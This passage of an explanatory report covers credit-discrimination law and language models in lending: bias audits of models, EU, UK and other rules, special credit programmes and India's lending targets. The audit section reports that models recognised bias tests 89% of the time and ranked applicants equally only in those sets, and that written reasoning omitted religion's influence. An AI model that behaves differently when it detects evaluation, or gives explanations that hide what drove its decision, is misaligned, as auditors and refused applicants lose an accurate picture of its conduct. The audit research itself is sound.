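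Three models also favoured applicants whose English seemed more proficient, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, which could disadvantage people because of their national origin. The audit looked for influences that the models left out of their written reasoning. In one test, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions, but its written reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of those cases. A lender that copied a model's explanation into a refusal letter could therefore give the applicant the wrong reason, although ECOA requires lenders to state the specific reason.

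Two other audits in 2026 found no clear gaps linked to names. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary study by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, tested the model Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a black or a white applicant. The model approved both groups at the same rate.

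In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models in September: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. They made 40,726 requests about lending, hiring and medical triage. For lending, they attached 40 names to each of 12 credit files and asked the models to rate applicants from 1 to 5, approve or refuse them, or rank four at a time. They planned 36 comparisons between white applicants and other groups, and none showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests.

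This is the best evidence on recent models, but it rests on only twelve synthetic credit files, and a name is a weak signal of race. The lending test could rule out a gap in ratings as large as the one an earlier study had found for charity applications, but it was too imprecise to rule out such a gap in rankings. Models also often detect audits. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what a set of identical applications was for, the models identified it as a test of bias 89% of the time, and they ranked all the applicants in such sets equally. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on sets in which the applicants' finances also varied, which the models rarely identified as tests.

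The order in which applicants were listed had at least as large an effect as any demographic trait. The first person on a list gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, whoever they were. List position is a poor reason to prefer one borrower over another, although this isn't discrimination against a protected group. A lender could avoid this effect by assessing applicants one at a time.

### How lenders might use language models

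Language models are not a standard way to score credit. Tripathy and Buckmann report that they usually predict less accurately than established models on tables of numbers, though the comparisons they cite date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. Bowen and colleagues did not expect lenders to use general-purpose models directly for underwriting. Surveys showing that most financial firms use AI cover everything from customer service to fraud detection, so they are weak evidence of how lenders make loan decisions.

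Researchers expect language models to support conventional scoring models, perhaps by extracting information from payslips, bank statements and letters. An audit that only asks a language model to approve or refuse a loan could then miss errors in the extracted information.

*MortarBench* (2026) tested language models on this kind of preparatory work for mortgages. The researchers added deposits from people with common names in different languages to applicants' bank statements, then checked whether the models classed the deposits as foreign. Models from the Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude families classed deposits from people with Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin Chinese names as foreign in all 120 cases, though a name does not show where money came from. On average, the rate of foreign classifications was 58.3 percentage points higher for non-English names than for English names. A purpose-built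 system that guided the models through the task reduced the gap to 33.1 points.

The test does not show that anyone would lose a loan, but a lender might ask for extra documents about a foreign deposit. Lenders already attribute many unexplained denials of Hispanic and Asian applicants to verification problems. Removing the applicant's name from the form would not prevent this error, because bank statements also name relatives, customers and employers, and the software may need those names to trace where the money came from.

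## Requirements in the European Union, the United Kingdom and elsewhere

While US federal agencies are withdrawing from disparate impact, the European Union and the United Kingdom still require lenders to justify neutral rules that disadvantage a protected group. EU data protection, AI and consumer credit laws also regulate scores and give applicants rights even when nobody has discriminated against them.

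### Indirect discrimination and proportionality

A neutral provision, criterion or practice is indirect discrimination if it would put people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage and the person responsible cannot justify it. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, it is justified only if it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary.

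The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained this test in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters about 1.7 metres up in other districts, but at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not easily read them. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The CJEU told the Bulgarian judge to ask whether a less harmful method would work and, if none would, whether the harm to residents was disproportionate to the aim. It added that the practice would be direct discrimination if the residents' ethnic origin had motivated it, a position close to the American view of redlining.

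The European test differs from the US three-step test in two ways that matter for scoring models. First, in the United States the person suing must propose the less discriminatory alternative, whereas in the EU, once the facts suggest discrimination, the lender must prove that its method is necessary. In principle, this means showing that no less discriminatory method would achieve the same aim. Second, a European court can weigh the harm against the benefit even when no alternative exists. In the running example, where the lender approves 90% of group A and 70% of group B, a US court would uphold the score if nobody could find a less discriminatory alternative, but a European court could still ask whether the gap is too large. It would probably accept a well-calibrated score, because EU law also requires lenders to refuse loans that people are unlikely to repay.

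### Which traits EU law protects in credit

Haipola, in a thesis on automated decisions, notes that the EU's equality directives differ in the traits and areas of life they cover. For lenders, this leaves gaps:

| Directive | Traits | Credit covered |
|---|---|---|
| Racial Equality Directive (2000) | Racial or ethnic origin | Credit offered to the public |
| Employment Equality Directive (2000) | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | None; it covers only work |
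| Goods and Services Directive (2004) | Sex | Credit offered to the public |
| Consumer Credit Directive (2023) | Nationality, residence and the traits in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as age, disability, religion and language | Most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages |

A mortgage applicant disadvantaged by an age rule therefore has to rely mainly on national law. Many countries, including Finland, go further than the directives require.

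### The Finnish decision on a lender's scores

In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated rural area, tried to buy building materials online on credit. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him. The lender's scoring method used sex, age, language and place of residence. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports that the lender did not assess his individual finances.

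Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the lender on 21 March 2018. The protected traits were inputs to the score, so the tribunal treated the case as direct discrimination and did not need statistics on how the method affected different groups. Because several traits had combined to disadvantage the applicant, the tribunal called this multiple discrimination. The lender had defended its method on economic grounds, Equinet reports, but the tribunal prohibited the lender from continuing to use it and set a fine of €100,000, payable only if the lender disobeyed.

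Such a method can be unfair to individuals even if its averages are right, because lenders who use it refuse low-risk people along with the rest of their group. The applicant in Finland was a man who spoke the majority language, so the case shows that these laws also protect people outside disadvantaged groups.

US law would treat the four inputs differently. ECOA bars lenders from scoring applicants on sex, but would let a statistically sound system deduct points for this applicant's age. It does not list language or rural residence as prohibited grounds, though either could be a proxy for national origin or race.

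The Finnish decision provides little guidance on a score that uses payment history and still produces unequal results, because that would raise the question of indirect discrimination. In response to the applicant's other complaint, Finland's data protection authority later ordered Svea Ekonomi to change how it processed data and to explain the logic of its automated decision to him, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

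### SCHUFA and the companies that sell scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied scores to banks.

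In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores. The CJEU reasoned that a narrower definition would leave applicants without an explanation, because the agency could say that it had not made the decision and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

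Such a score is therefore illegal unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the applicant has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The safeguards must include human intervention and measures to prevent discriminatory effects. This places duties on score sellers, whereas ECOA applies only to creditors. The ruling does not define a discriminatory effect or limit differences between groups. A bank might avoid the ruling by giving the score less weight and having staff make real decisions.

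On the same day, the court ruled that private agencies cannot keep records of a discharge from remaining debts for longer than the public insolvency register does (CJEU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). In Germany the limit is six months, but the agencies had kept the records for three years.

### What an explanation must contain

A second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), and she wanted an explanation.

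According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. One suitable method is to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that an extra €200 of monthly income would have led to approval. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically exempt trade secrets from disclosure.

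These explanations help people find errors in their own records, but they are of little use for detecting discrimination between groups. A woman may learn why a lender refused her without learning how often it refuses other women, or whether another model would work as well with a smaller gap between the refusal rates for women and men.

### Bias testing under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or calculate their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it, and a bank that builds its own model is both. Whether a simple scorecard counts as an AI system is disputed, because the Act defines AI systems partly by their capability to infer.

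Providers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) describes this as a new obligation. The data must also be sufficiently representative. Providers must pay special attention to cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in credit scoring, where a lender gets no repayment record from the people it refuses.

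Lenders that deploy a scoring system must assess its likely effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must also tell applicants that they are using it and assign people to oversee it. Neither providers nor deployers have to meet a numerical standard such as the four-fifths benchmark. The Act requires providers to look for bias, but equality law determines which differences are illegal.

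These duties were to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Union also exempted most high-risk systems already in use by that date unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that launches a model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties for years, although credit models lose accuracy and lenders eventually have to rebuild them. The regulation does not specify in these provisions whether retraining the same model on newer data is a significant change.

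### Permission to use sensitive data

Testing a model for racial bias requires data on race, but the GDPR generally prohibits processing "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so European lenders can more easily test for gaps between men and women or between age groups.

The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special categories to look for bias. The 2026 regulation replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The use must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the company must meet six conditions:

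- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
- The company limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- It gives access only to authorised people, who must keep the data confidential, and documents that access.
- No other party receives or has access to the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
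- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The wording keeps the strict standard that the EU's data protection bodies requested in a January 2026 joint opinion, summarised by the National Law Review. Article 4a already applies, so that lenders can prepare before their testing duties start. For deployers and systems that are not high-risk, the regulation states that the permission creates no obligation to test.

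Some of these conditions make thorough auditing difficult. The ban on sharing could prevent a bank from sending applicants' ethnicity to the company that supplied its model, or to an outside auditor. Early deletion could make it harder to check whether a gap has returned. Even with permission, a lender would have to estimate applicants' ethnicity or ask them for it, and they could decline to answer. An estimate would probably need the same permission, because the GDPR's ban covers data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin. The estimate's accuracy would also be hard to check without reliable records.

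### The Consumer Credit Directive

EU states must apply the new Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026. A directive binds states to a result but leaves them to write the national rules (Library of Congress, *European Union*, 2023). This one prohibits discrimination in access to consumer credit on the grounds in the table above, though lenders may offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. A difference in default risk could qualify, but the directive does not specify how large or how well proven it must be.

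Lenders must assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about income, spending and other financial circumstances. They must not use special categories of data, such as ethnicity, or information from social networks for this assessment, although the AI Act allows them to use ethnicity to test a model for bias.

Under the directive, an applicant whose assessment involves automated processing can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The GDPR's right covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so the directive closes part of the gap left by the SCHUFA ruling. A bank cannot avoid this review by having an employee approve the model's recommendation. The reviewer can apply the same lending policy, so the result may stay the same.

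### Germany's list of banned inputs

Germany implemented the directive and responded to the SCHUFA ruling in one law. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) bans creating a score from age, sex, names, addresses, social network data, special categories of data or information about payments into and out of bank accounts. Any other input must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method.

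On request, the company that created the score must disclose the data and criteria it used, the relative weights of the most influential ones, the meaning of the score and who received it. The applicant can also contest a decision based on the score and have a person decide.

The list removes obvious proxies, but it may also exclude data that would narrow a gap. A German lender probably could not use the cash-flow variable that narrowed the gap in the running example to calculate a score, because it came from applicants' bank accounts. The lender must still check income and spending. Excluding sex as a variable could also hurt women, as it did in the simulations by Kelley and colleagues. It is unclear whether a lender may use sex during training only to narrow a gap, because training is arguably part of creating the score.

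Bitkom (2026), a trade association for the digital industry, objected to the complete ban on address data, which the previous law had allowed as one input among others. It also argued that the draft didn't provide legal certainty. The ban could face a challenge. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) notes that the directive generally doesn't let states adopt stricter consumer protection rules. The CJEU also held in the SCHUFA case that states may not add their own conditions to several of the GDPR's general grounds for processing data. Germany can answer that the same ruling requires any law authorising automated scores to prevent discriminatory effects, and that banning certain inputs is one way to do this.

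### How far states have implemented the directive

Most EU member states missed the 20 November 2025 deadline for passing national rules. The European Commission sent formal warnings to 23 of the 27 for failing to report full implementation, according to Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*. The warnings were part of the Commission's January 2026 round, according to its list for Estonia (European Commission, 2026). Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia received none.

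A country that received a warning may still have had a law. France was among the 23 countries warned, although Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* lists its rules as complete in September 2025. Germany passed its law in April 2026, too late for the first deadline but in time for the rules to apply in November, according to Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026). A government bill in the Austrian Parliament would create a new Consumer Credit Act with fines for every breach of the directive's duties.

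These delays matter because applicants generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private lender. Where a state has no implementing law, they must rely on existing national law, the GDPR and the older equality rules.

### The United Kingdom

The Equality Act 2010 bans direct and indirect discrimination by providers of services, including lenders. For services, the Act covers race, sex, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, and pregnancy and maternity. Financial services have a broad exception for age. A lender may use age to assess risk if the assessment relies on relevant information from a source it is reasonable to trust.

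A lender can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), an employment case, the UK Supreme Court held that claimants need not explain why a rule disadvantages their group. Older and ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test less often than others, for unknown reasons. The Court let them rely on the statistics, but they still had to show that the test had put them at that disadvantage. This standard is easier to apply to a complex credit model than the US Supreme Court's requirement of a strong causal connection in *Inclusive Communities*, because an applicant would not have to identify which combination of inputs caused the gap.

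The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lenders, has not written separate fairness rules for AI models. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others, but sets no benchmark for the size of a gap. A literature review the FCA published in 2024 identified past decisions, historical exclusion and unrepresentative samples as the main possible sources of bias in machine learning. It recommended combining technical corrections with human review.

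UK lenders have had a clearer legal basis than EU lenders for collecting sensitive data. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, subject to safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions, but people can still get information about a significant decision, contest it and ask for human intervention.

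### South Korea, Brazil and South Africa

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It treats AI for loan screening as high-impact and requires the companies that provide it to manage risks, arrange human oversight and explain the main criteria behind a result as far as technically possible. The government has delayed fines for at least a year. The Act sets no limit on differences between groups, but a separate financial consumer law prohibits unjustified discrimination on grounds such as sex, education and disability.

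Brazil's credit registry law restricts inputs more directly, barring scores from using sex, health, social or ethnic origin, religious or political beliefs, or anything unrelated to credit risk. Under the country's data protection law, people can request a review of automated decisions that define their credit profile. If a company withholds the criteria as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The applicant may then depend on a regulator to investigate group differences as well as individual errors, unlike the Austrian customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

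South Africa's National Credit Act lets lenders choose their own scoring models, but prohibits models that sort people on constitutionally protected grounds. Those grounds include race, sex, age and language, so the Finnish lender's method would probably have been illegal there too.

### What lenders must measure, disclose and justify

| Place | Measure | Disclose to applicants | Justify |
|---|---|---|---|
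| United States | No general duty to test scores; mortgage lenders report applicants' race and sex | Specific reasons for a refusal | Unequal effects in home loans, and in other credit under some state laws |
| European Union | Possible bias in the data for high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 | How the automated assessment used their data | Unequal effects by ethnicity or sex, and by other traits under national law |
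| United Kingdom | Differences in outcomes between groups of customers | Information about significant automated decisions | Unequal effects on most protected groups, with an exception for age |
| South Korea | Risks of high-impact AI | Main criteria behind a result, where technically possible | Differences in treatment on grounds such as sex or disability |
| Brazil | No general duty; the regulator may audit | Criteria behind an automated decision, subject to trade secrets | The relevance of each input to credit risk |

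Even a strong right to challenge unequal effects is hard to use without data on those effects. If groups A and B in the running example were ethnic groups in the EU, an applicant from B could require the lender to justify the gap, but she would first need evidence of it. She would know only her own result, and the lender might never have recorded applicants' ethnicity. American mortgage applicants can at least consult public records of approvals by race.

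Under the 2026 regulation, national bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents created under the AI Act through the authority that supervises the system, if they need them for their work. An equality body could then use a lender's bias tests to support an applicant's case. This will help less with older models, because a lender whose system is exempt may have no such tests.

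## Special credit programmes and lending targets for protected groups

A duty not to discriminate limits how a lender chooses among applicants but doesn't require extra loans. Some laws also allow, encourage or require lending to particular groups or areas. ECOA lets American lenders run programmes for people who would otherwise lack credit, and until July 2026 a bank could restrict such a programme to black or female applicants. The US Community Reinvestment Act presses banks to serve poorer areas, and India requires banks to direct a fixed share of their lending to listed sectors and groups.

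In the running example, the lender refuses everyone in the high-risk band, 100 people from group A and 300 from group B. It treats applicants with equal risk equally, so it has not committed disparate treatment. If the law permitted the lender to favour B, it could lend to some of those 300 while still refusing the 100 from A. A lending target would penalise it for lending too little to B, regardless of the applicants' risk.

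### What ECOA permits

The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* allow a lender to refuse credit to someone outside the group that a special credit programme is meant to serve. A white applicant turned away from a programme for black applicants would therefore have no claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The exemption covers assistance programmes that a law expressly authorises for economically disadvantaged people, and programmes that a non-profit runs for its members or for such people. It also covers programmes that a for-profit lender offers "to meet special social needs", provided they follow standards set by the regulator.

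Under the standards in force until July 2026, a for-profit lender set up a programme in three steps:

1. It identified a class of people who would probably be refused under its usual standards, or would get worse terms. It could rely on its own research or on outside data, such as HMDA records combined with local demographics.
2. It wrote a plan that named the class, set out the lending standards and gave an end date or a date for review.
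3. It asked applicants about the trait that defined the class, which it normally could not do, and treated everyone within the class alike.

In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board gave the example of a credit programme for impoverished American Indians. The lender could refuse everyone else, but could not prefer men to women among the American Indian applicants. Lenders did not need advance approval, and the CFPB does not certify programmes, so lenders bore the risk of misjudging the rules.

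Special credit programmes usually offer lower down payments, waived mortgage insurance and lower interest rates, according to *An Innovative Approach to Expanding Homeownership in Underserved Communities* (Neal, Mehrotra and Berry, 2026). They are a small part of the market. In 2023, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought about 15,000 mortgages made through these programmes, or 0.8% of their purchases. One consumer group told the CFPB that the two companies bought 57,282 such loans from 2022 to 2024 and paid $81.9 million in subsidies, or about $1,430 per loan.

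The CFPB also cites Wells Fargo, which set aside $150 million in 2022 to lower mortgage rates for black customers, and compares this with the bank's $38 billion of mortgage lending in 2024. This understates the programme's size because it compares a subsidy with the full value of loans. If each borrower had received $5,000, the money would have reached 30,000 people.

### A non-profit programme in Minnesota

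Twin Cities Habitat, a housing charity, began a programme in 2022 for US-born black people descended from slaves. It accepts credit scores as low as 580, or other evidence of creditworthiness, and allows more debt relative to income than usual. Participants need two years of continuous employment. They take classes in groups of 12 to 30 and can receive up to $50,000 towards a down payment and other costs.

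Twin Cities Habitat's *Advancing Black Homeownership Program Sees Impactful Results* reports that 59 of 119 participants had bought homes. The charity puts the success rate for these households at 47%, up from 11% before the programme. It had paid out $1.48 million, or about $25,000 for each home bought.

The rise is large, but the charity had no comparison group, and people who join a new programme may be more determined to buy than earlier clients. The programme also combined money, coaching and looser credit standards, so it is impossible to tell from the figures which of these mattered. The charity gives no default rates, which a lender would need before copying the 580 minimum.

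### Washington's programme and the case against it

Washington State runs a much larger programme, the Covenant Homeownership Program, which makes interest-free second mortgages to first-time buyers. A $100 fee on recording property documents funds it. Applicants must show that they or their ancestors lived in the state before April 1968, when the Fair Housing Act became law. Bloomberg Law's *Washington Dodges Bias Claims Over Race-Based Mortgage Loans* (2026) lists the eligible groups as black, Hispanic, Native American, Alaska Native, Pacific Islander, Korean and Asian Indian residents.

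In its first year the programme lent more than $60 million to over 500 households, with an average loan of $110,000, according to Tri-Cities Business News' *Feds launch probe into Washington program to redress housing discrimination*. The state later raised the income limit from 100% to 120% of the area median and began forgiving lower-income borrowers' loans after five years.

In its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the Foundation Against Intolerance and Racism objects that Washington State restricts help with high house prices by race, though many residents of every race cannot afford a home. The lawsuit relies on the Equal Protection Clause, which applies because this is a government programme.

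Courts accept a racial preference more readily as a remedy for a government's own past discrimination than as a response to discrimination in society generally, so the two sides disagree about whose past conduct is relevant. The state's lawyers, in Pacifica Law Group's *Federal Judge Denies Request to Halt WA Program that Addresses Racial Disparities* (2026), say that Washington took part in redlining and racial covenants. In a March 2026 letter, HUD replied that the housing commission running the programme does not appear to have made or denied loans by race before 2024. HUD's point matters only if a court considers the commission separately from the state that created it.

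On 9 February 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the programme, as Orrick's *Court declines to halt Washington’s racial equity homeownership program* (2026) reports. He thought the foundation was unlikely to win its constitutional claim but allowed the case to continue.

### The restrictions of 2026

The CFPB's rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who may join a special credit programme. They may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but on much stricter conditions. The lender's written plan must give evidence of need and explain why a programme that did not use a protected trait would not work. The programme may serve only people the lender would otherwise refuse, so it can no longer just offer better terms to people who already qualify. The old standards still apply to loans made before 21 July 2026.

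The lender must also have evidence that, without the programme, each borrower would be unable to get the credit because of the trait. A bank that wanted to help widows would have to show that each one would be refused for being a widow. But refusing her for that reason violates ECOA, and consumer groups told the CFPB that no lender would document its own violation. The agency answered that a lender seeking an exception to ECOA's central ban should have to explain why the trait makes credit unavailable, "including from that creditor". That answer leaves open how a law-abiding lender could produce the evidence. Venable expects the rule to make lenders less likely to adopt these programmes (*CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).

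The rule largely does not affect programmes for older borrowers, because ECOA separately lets lenders favour people aged 62 or over. Most government and non-profit programmes are also unaffected, including those in Minnesota and Washington. But the rule's limits apply to for-profit programmes and to those in which a for-profit lender "participates", so a charity that works with a bank could be unsure whether its programme is covered.

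Federal agencies have withdrawn the guidance that encouraged lenders to start programmes:

| Guidance | Issued | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| HUD's two documents on such programmes under the Fair Housing Act | December 2021 | September 2025 |
| CFPB advisory opinion on writing a plan | December 2020 | 17 June 2026 |
| Joint statement by eight agencies | February 2022 | 25 August 2026, by seven of them |

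The CFPB called its advisory opinion "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. The Federal Reserve Board, the eighth agency behind the joint statement, withdrew it separately, according to Cooley's *Federal Agencies Rescind Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs*.

HUD's withdrawal matters most for mortgages, because the Fair Housing Act also covers them and ECOA's exemption protects lenders only from claims under ECOA. HUD had assured lenders that a programme that met ECOA's conditions would also comply with the Fair Housing Act. Without that assurance, even a charity that the CFPB's rule does not affect could face a Fair Housing Act claim from someone it denied a home loan because of race.

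### Whether the programmes are discrimination

The CFPB argues that a programme based on a protected trait "inherently discriminates against ineligible individuals" and so conflicts with ECOA's aim of making credit equally available. It reads the exemption for special credit programmes narrowly. In 1976 the members of Congress who negotiated the final text wrote that the exemption was for cases where people "would effectively be denied credit" without it. The agency found no evidence that this still happens in any credit market because of race, colour, national origin or sex. If refusals have another cause, such as a short credit history, it thinks lenders should base eligibility on that cause.

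It also cites *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious college admissions, but it does not call ECOA's exemption unconstitutional. The seven agencies' *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026) goes further, stating that federal law authorises no general "equity" programmes "absent specific cases of unlawful discrimination".

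Opponents reply that Congress has settled the question. The National Fair Housing Alliance stressed that the statute itself allows such programmes, according to Smith's *NFHA Statement Condemning Federal Rollback of Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026). Others told the CFPB that only Congress can decide the programmes are no longer needed, and that the committee reports discuss them under the heading "Affirmative Action Programs". They also said that the Equal Protection Clause does not bind private lenders, and accused the CFPB of relying on committee reports here after dismissing them when it considered disparate impact. The agency answers that it needs some guide to what Congress meant because the phrase "special social needs" is open-ended.

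Congress let the regulator set standards for for-profit programmes, so the CFPB can fairly argue that it may tighten those standards and perhaps exclude some traits. But that power is a weak basis for a condition that no lender can lawfully meet, and requiring evidence about each borrower comes close to imposing one. The agencies' broader statement is harder to defend, because the statute exempts qualifying programmes without requiring proof that anyone broke the law.

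### Choosing people by place or income instead

The CFPB says that a programme needs no exemption if it is open to every race in a chosen area or income range, provided that limit isn't a pretext. The Inspire100 mortgage, which Neal and colleagues studied, works this way. Community lenders offer loans for the full price of a home, without mortgage insurance, to buyers of any race with a credit score of at least 660.

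In the running example, a neutral programme that helped everyone in the high-risk band would have to make 400 loans to reach the 300 people from B. At an expected loss of 14 each, it would cost 5,600, compared with 4,200 for a programme limited to B. The extra 1,400 would help 100 people from A who have the same 40% risk. The CFPB's objection is essentially that a programme limited to B would exclude these people.

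A programme could instead cover one neighbourhood. If South is 70% B and each group's refusal rate is the same in North and South, a programme for South's refused applicants would reach 210 people from B and 30 from A. It would miss the 90 refused people from B who live in North.

Targeting real neighbourhoods can work much less well. Urban Institute's *How People-Based Special Purpose Credit Programs Can Reduce the Racial Homeownership Gap* reports that black people are only the third-largest racial group in formerly redlined areas, and that those areas hold 8% of the country's black population. The Washington State Housing Finance Commission (2025) likewise says research for its programme found that a design not aimed at the excluded groups would fail to remedy the disparities. These findings are a good reason to doubt programmes based on old redlining maps, but a weaker reason to doubt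 those that choose people by wealth or credit history.

### The Community Reinvestment Act

Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, US regulators assess how well a bank serves the communities where it operates, including low- and moderate-income areas, where the typical income is below 80% of the surrounding area's median. They look at where the bank lends and at its borrowers' incomes. The Act doesn't set a fixed share of loans that must go to these areas or to lower-income borrowers, and banks are expected to lend safely.

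A bank with a poor rating may have trouble merging with another bank or opening branches, as Venable notes. This gives banks that plan to expand a strong reason to lend in poorer areas, but the rating matters less to banks with no such plans. The Act does not cover non-bank lenders, which include many online lenders.

A bank can earn a good rating under the Act without narrowing a racial gap, for instance by lending to white borrowers in poor rural areas. Some banks used special purpose programmes both to improve their rating and to narrow the gap. ICBA's *Agencies rescind SPCP statement* (2026), from a trade group for community banks, opposed the ban on using race and sex, partly because the ban makes the programmes less useful for meeting the Act's requirements.

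### India's priority sector targets

India sets numbers. Under the Reserve Bank of India's 2025 directions, most large commercial banks must direct 40% of their adjusted lending to priority sectors such as farming, small business, education and housing. Within that total are these smaller targets:

| Borrowers | Minimum share of adjusted lending |
|---|---|
| Agriculture | 18% |
| Small and marginal farmers (part of agriculture) | 10% |
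| Micro-enterprises | 7.5% |
| "Weaker sections" | 12% |

The weaker sections include Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (groups the constitution singles out for protection), religious minorities, people with disabilities and women with small loans. They also include small and marginal farmers, so a bank that meets the 10% target for those farmers needs only two more percentage points to reach 12%. It can make these up by lending to whichever category is cheapest to serve, so the target does not guarantee a share to any particular caste or religious group.

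A bank that falls short of its lending targets must place money in low-yielding development funds. It can also buy certificates from a bank that has exceeded its targets, without taking over the loans or their risk.

The best evidence on whether the policy raises lending comes from small firms. In *Do Firms Want to Borrow More?* (2014), Banerjee and Duflo studied a 1998 change that made larger firms eligible for priority lending, and its partial reversal in 2000. Newly eligible firms borrowed more from banks, and their sales and profits grew faster. They did not just use the new credit to replace other loans, so many had probably been short of credit. Because these firms qualified by size, the study does not show how much the 12% target helps disadvantaged castes or minorities.

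Evidence on repayment is less favourable, though it concerns political pressure more than the targets themselves. In *Fixing Market Failures or Fixing Elections?* (2009), Cole found that farm lending by government-owned banks grew 5 to 10 percentage points faster in election years. Elections also affected repayment, and the extra credit did not measurably raise farm output. Directed lending can reach borrowers whom banks had neglected, but politicians can also use it to win votes rather than to meet need.

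### What each design asks of a scoring model

| Design | What the lender must know | Effect on the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Duty not to discriminate | Applicants' risk; group membership only for audits | The same for every group |
| Special purpose programme | Who belongs to the class, and whom the usual standards would refuse | Looser for the class |
| Community Reinvestment Act | Applicants' income and location | The bank decides |
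| Indian target | Which category each loan belongs to | Loose enough to fill the share, unless the bank buys certificates |

The statute permits special purpose programmes, which can amount to a separate cutoff for each group. Under the Indian design, the cutoff instead depends on how much more the bank needs to lend to meet its target. Suppose the example lender's loans to B had to equal 45% of all the loans it made the previous year. If it made 1,600 loans that year, it would need to make 720 to B, 20 more than it makes now, and would expect to lose 280 on the extra loans. Refusing applicants from A would not help it meet the target, because India bases the target on the previous year's lending. The lender would prefer to buy certificates instead of making the extra loans if they cost less than 14 per loan.

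None of these designs makes a risky loan safer. NCLC (2021) argued that special purpose programmes should avoid the conventional use of credit scores, and the Minnesota programme, which accepts other evidence, fits that advice. In the example, the cash-flow variable lets the lender approve 100 of B's high-risk applicants at a profit without any programme. The remaining 200 have an average default risk of 54%. To help them without leaving most in default, a programme would have to lower the risk itself, perhaps through smaller loans or grants towards the down payment.
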